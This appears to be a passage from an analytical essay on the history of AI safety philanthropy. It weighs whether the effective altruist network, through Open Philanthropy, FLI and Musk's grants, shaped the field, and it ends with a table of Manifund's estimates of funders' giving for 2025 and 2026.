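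Musk's money had a more mixed effect. A large new donor makes a cause look more respectable but less neglected. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy didn't know what would be left to fund after Musk's $10 million. It ranked AI in a second tier with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, and its first priority was to hire someone for biosecurity. Fourteen months later Karnofsky planned to give AI more senior staff time than any other cause. By then Musk had turned most of his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor of that size who was concerned with AI risk. Karnofsky had also come to believe that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

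Musk's gift created the competition that led to Open Philanthropy's first large AI grant. Through it, Open Philanthropy also got 300 applications to read and a working relationship with Daniel Dewey, who later ran its AI programme. About 64% of the money in the table of Open Philanthropy's early grants went to FLI and OpenAI, both of which Musk had supported first. The $30 million for OpenAI accounts for nearly all of that, so the share is better evidence of one big decision than of a habit of following Musk.

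The experts' opinion reached Open Philanthropy partly through the network, since Tallinn had paid for the conference and people from the network attended it. But dozens of other researchers also attended, and those who signed a letter did so voluntarily. Most likely, the network had largely persuaded Open Philanthropy by 2014, and outside academics made it confident enough to start spending. It would probably have started without them, perhaps a year or two later.

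### The cases for and against the network explanation

A defender of the network explanation can argue that the network's money determined which kinds of work from Musk's first round continued to get funding after 2015. That round paid for work on liability, weapons and jobs as part of AI safety. Open Philanthropy judged that it would probably not have funded the six policy and strategy projects itself, but it later supported Russell and Liang on a much larger scale. FLI's second call required a link to AGI, and Sebastian Farquhar left the grants on liability and weapons out of his count of the field. By 2018 a scholar of liability had little chance of getting money for "AI safety" from either FLI or Open Philanthropy.

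The weak point in this argument is that FLI wrote the second call, and its stated reason was that many other funders had taken up nearer-term problems. Scholars of law, weapons and labour also found money elsewhere, including from the Leverhulme Trust and the 2017 fund. The network may have influenced which work people called AI safety without stopping anyone from studying other problems with AI. The name probably mattered less than the funding to researchers who needed a salary, but it could matter a great deal to a government choosing whom to invite for advice on AI safety.

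The defender's other good argument is that some of the overlap on government and company routes comes from the network's own people. David Dalrymple at ARIA, Jade Leung at the AI Security Institute and Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI all came out of the network. This seems right, so the ratings above probably make these routes look more independent than they were. However, ARIA funded mathematical proofs while Open Philanthropy mostly funded experiments. Knowing that a former FHI researcher was in charge, you could have predicted that the programme would be about advanced AI, but not much about its methods.

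Critics of the network explanation can point to Open Philanthropy's technical agenda, which looks like ordinary computer science. In 2015 its advisers Amodei and Steinhardt recommended research on learning values, recognising uncertainty, coping with new conditions, making decisions understandable and designing better interfaces. Most of these were established topics in machine learning. The university grants went to people who had built their careers on similar problems, and MIRI's distinctive mathematics got less than a quarter of the money, even with OpenAI excluded from the total.

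A defender would answer that Amodei and Steinhardt belonged to both the machine learning field and the effective altruist network. Steinhardt was a doctoral student in machine learning who also held FLI's grant for CFAR's summer school. A list of topics doesn't show which part of his background it came from. The critics have a stronger case with MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.25 million in two years despite serious doubts about the research. An unknown institute with the same agenda that raised the same doubts would probably have got less, or nothing. Open Philanthropy did see some value in MIRI's work, but knowing its people must have made that easier.

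The critics' best evidence comes from the funders that took up the subject late. The NSF's reviewers, Schmidt Sciences and DARPA chose robustness, testing and interpretability after language models had made AI's failures obvious. None of them needed to have read Bostrom to think that a system should behave as intended. But all three acted after the network had spent most of a decade paying for conferences, students and papers on these subjects. Finding a funder with the same purpose and no exposure to that work would settle the matter, but no such funder is known from before 2015, and later ones could hardly have avoided the exposure.

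### Was there enough outside money to matter?

AI Impacts found that most of the money for technical research at universities in 2016 came through FLI. Musk's money made up about $2 million of the field's $6.56 million that year, or 30%, if FLI's grantees spent their awards as quickly as Farquhar assumed and Open Philanthropy's contribution is left out. Under Farquhar's forecast for 2017, the share would fall to about 16% as the field grew. He also warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the grants to FLI's researchers and to FHI ended. Open Philanthropy's four-year awards to Liang, Levine and Dragan began in time to reduce the shortfall.

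In November 2026 Manifund, a grantmaking platform, estimated what each of the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and would give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
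| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | 6% | $138 million | 7% |

The estimates are rough. The $1 billion is what Coefficient Giving plans for catastrophic risks of all kinds, and Manifund counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. The 2025 figure is also far above the $205 million that Transformer reported for the whole period since January 2024, partly because it includes all of two funds, one of which also covers other dangers. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, is also supplying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money this year, so his share of the field is larger than the first row suggests.

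Of the funders listed, only the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are clearly outside the effective altruist network. Together they account for about 2% of the giving in 2025 and 15% of the giving expected in 2026. The 2026 figure depends on the OpenAI Foundation reaching $250 million. The resilience grants it has described total just over half that amount and are only partly for AI safety.

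A broader count adds money that Manifund leaves out of its totals. Humanity AI has promised about $100 million a year. The chip company NVIDIA has committed computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. ARIA's programme and the Alignment Project come to about $115 million over several years, and the eight grants that FLI lists for 2025 come to about $7 million. If all of this is included, along with $10 million expected from a new German fund, outside money makes up about 26% of the 2026 total. That is close to Musk's share in 2016, but this count includes research on jobs and journalism that few people in the field would call AI safety.

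The network's dominance therefore depends on how broadly one defines the field. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, donors gave some $583 million to AI of every kind between 2015 and early 2019. The early Open Philanthropy grants listed above equal about 8% of that. Open Philanthropy was a modest donor to AI research and education overall, though it dominated one small part of them.

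Outside money can still matter where the network spends little. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, but it could pay for much of the research on how AI affects workers and news. In alignment, an outside donor has to compete with a funder many times its size for the same few hundred researchers. The OpenAI Foundation is the only outside donor now rich enough to change that. By 1 November, it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.
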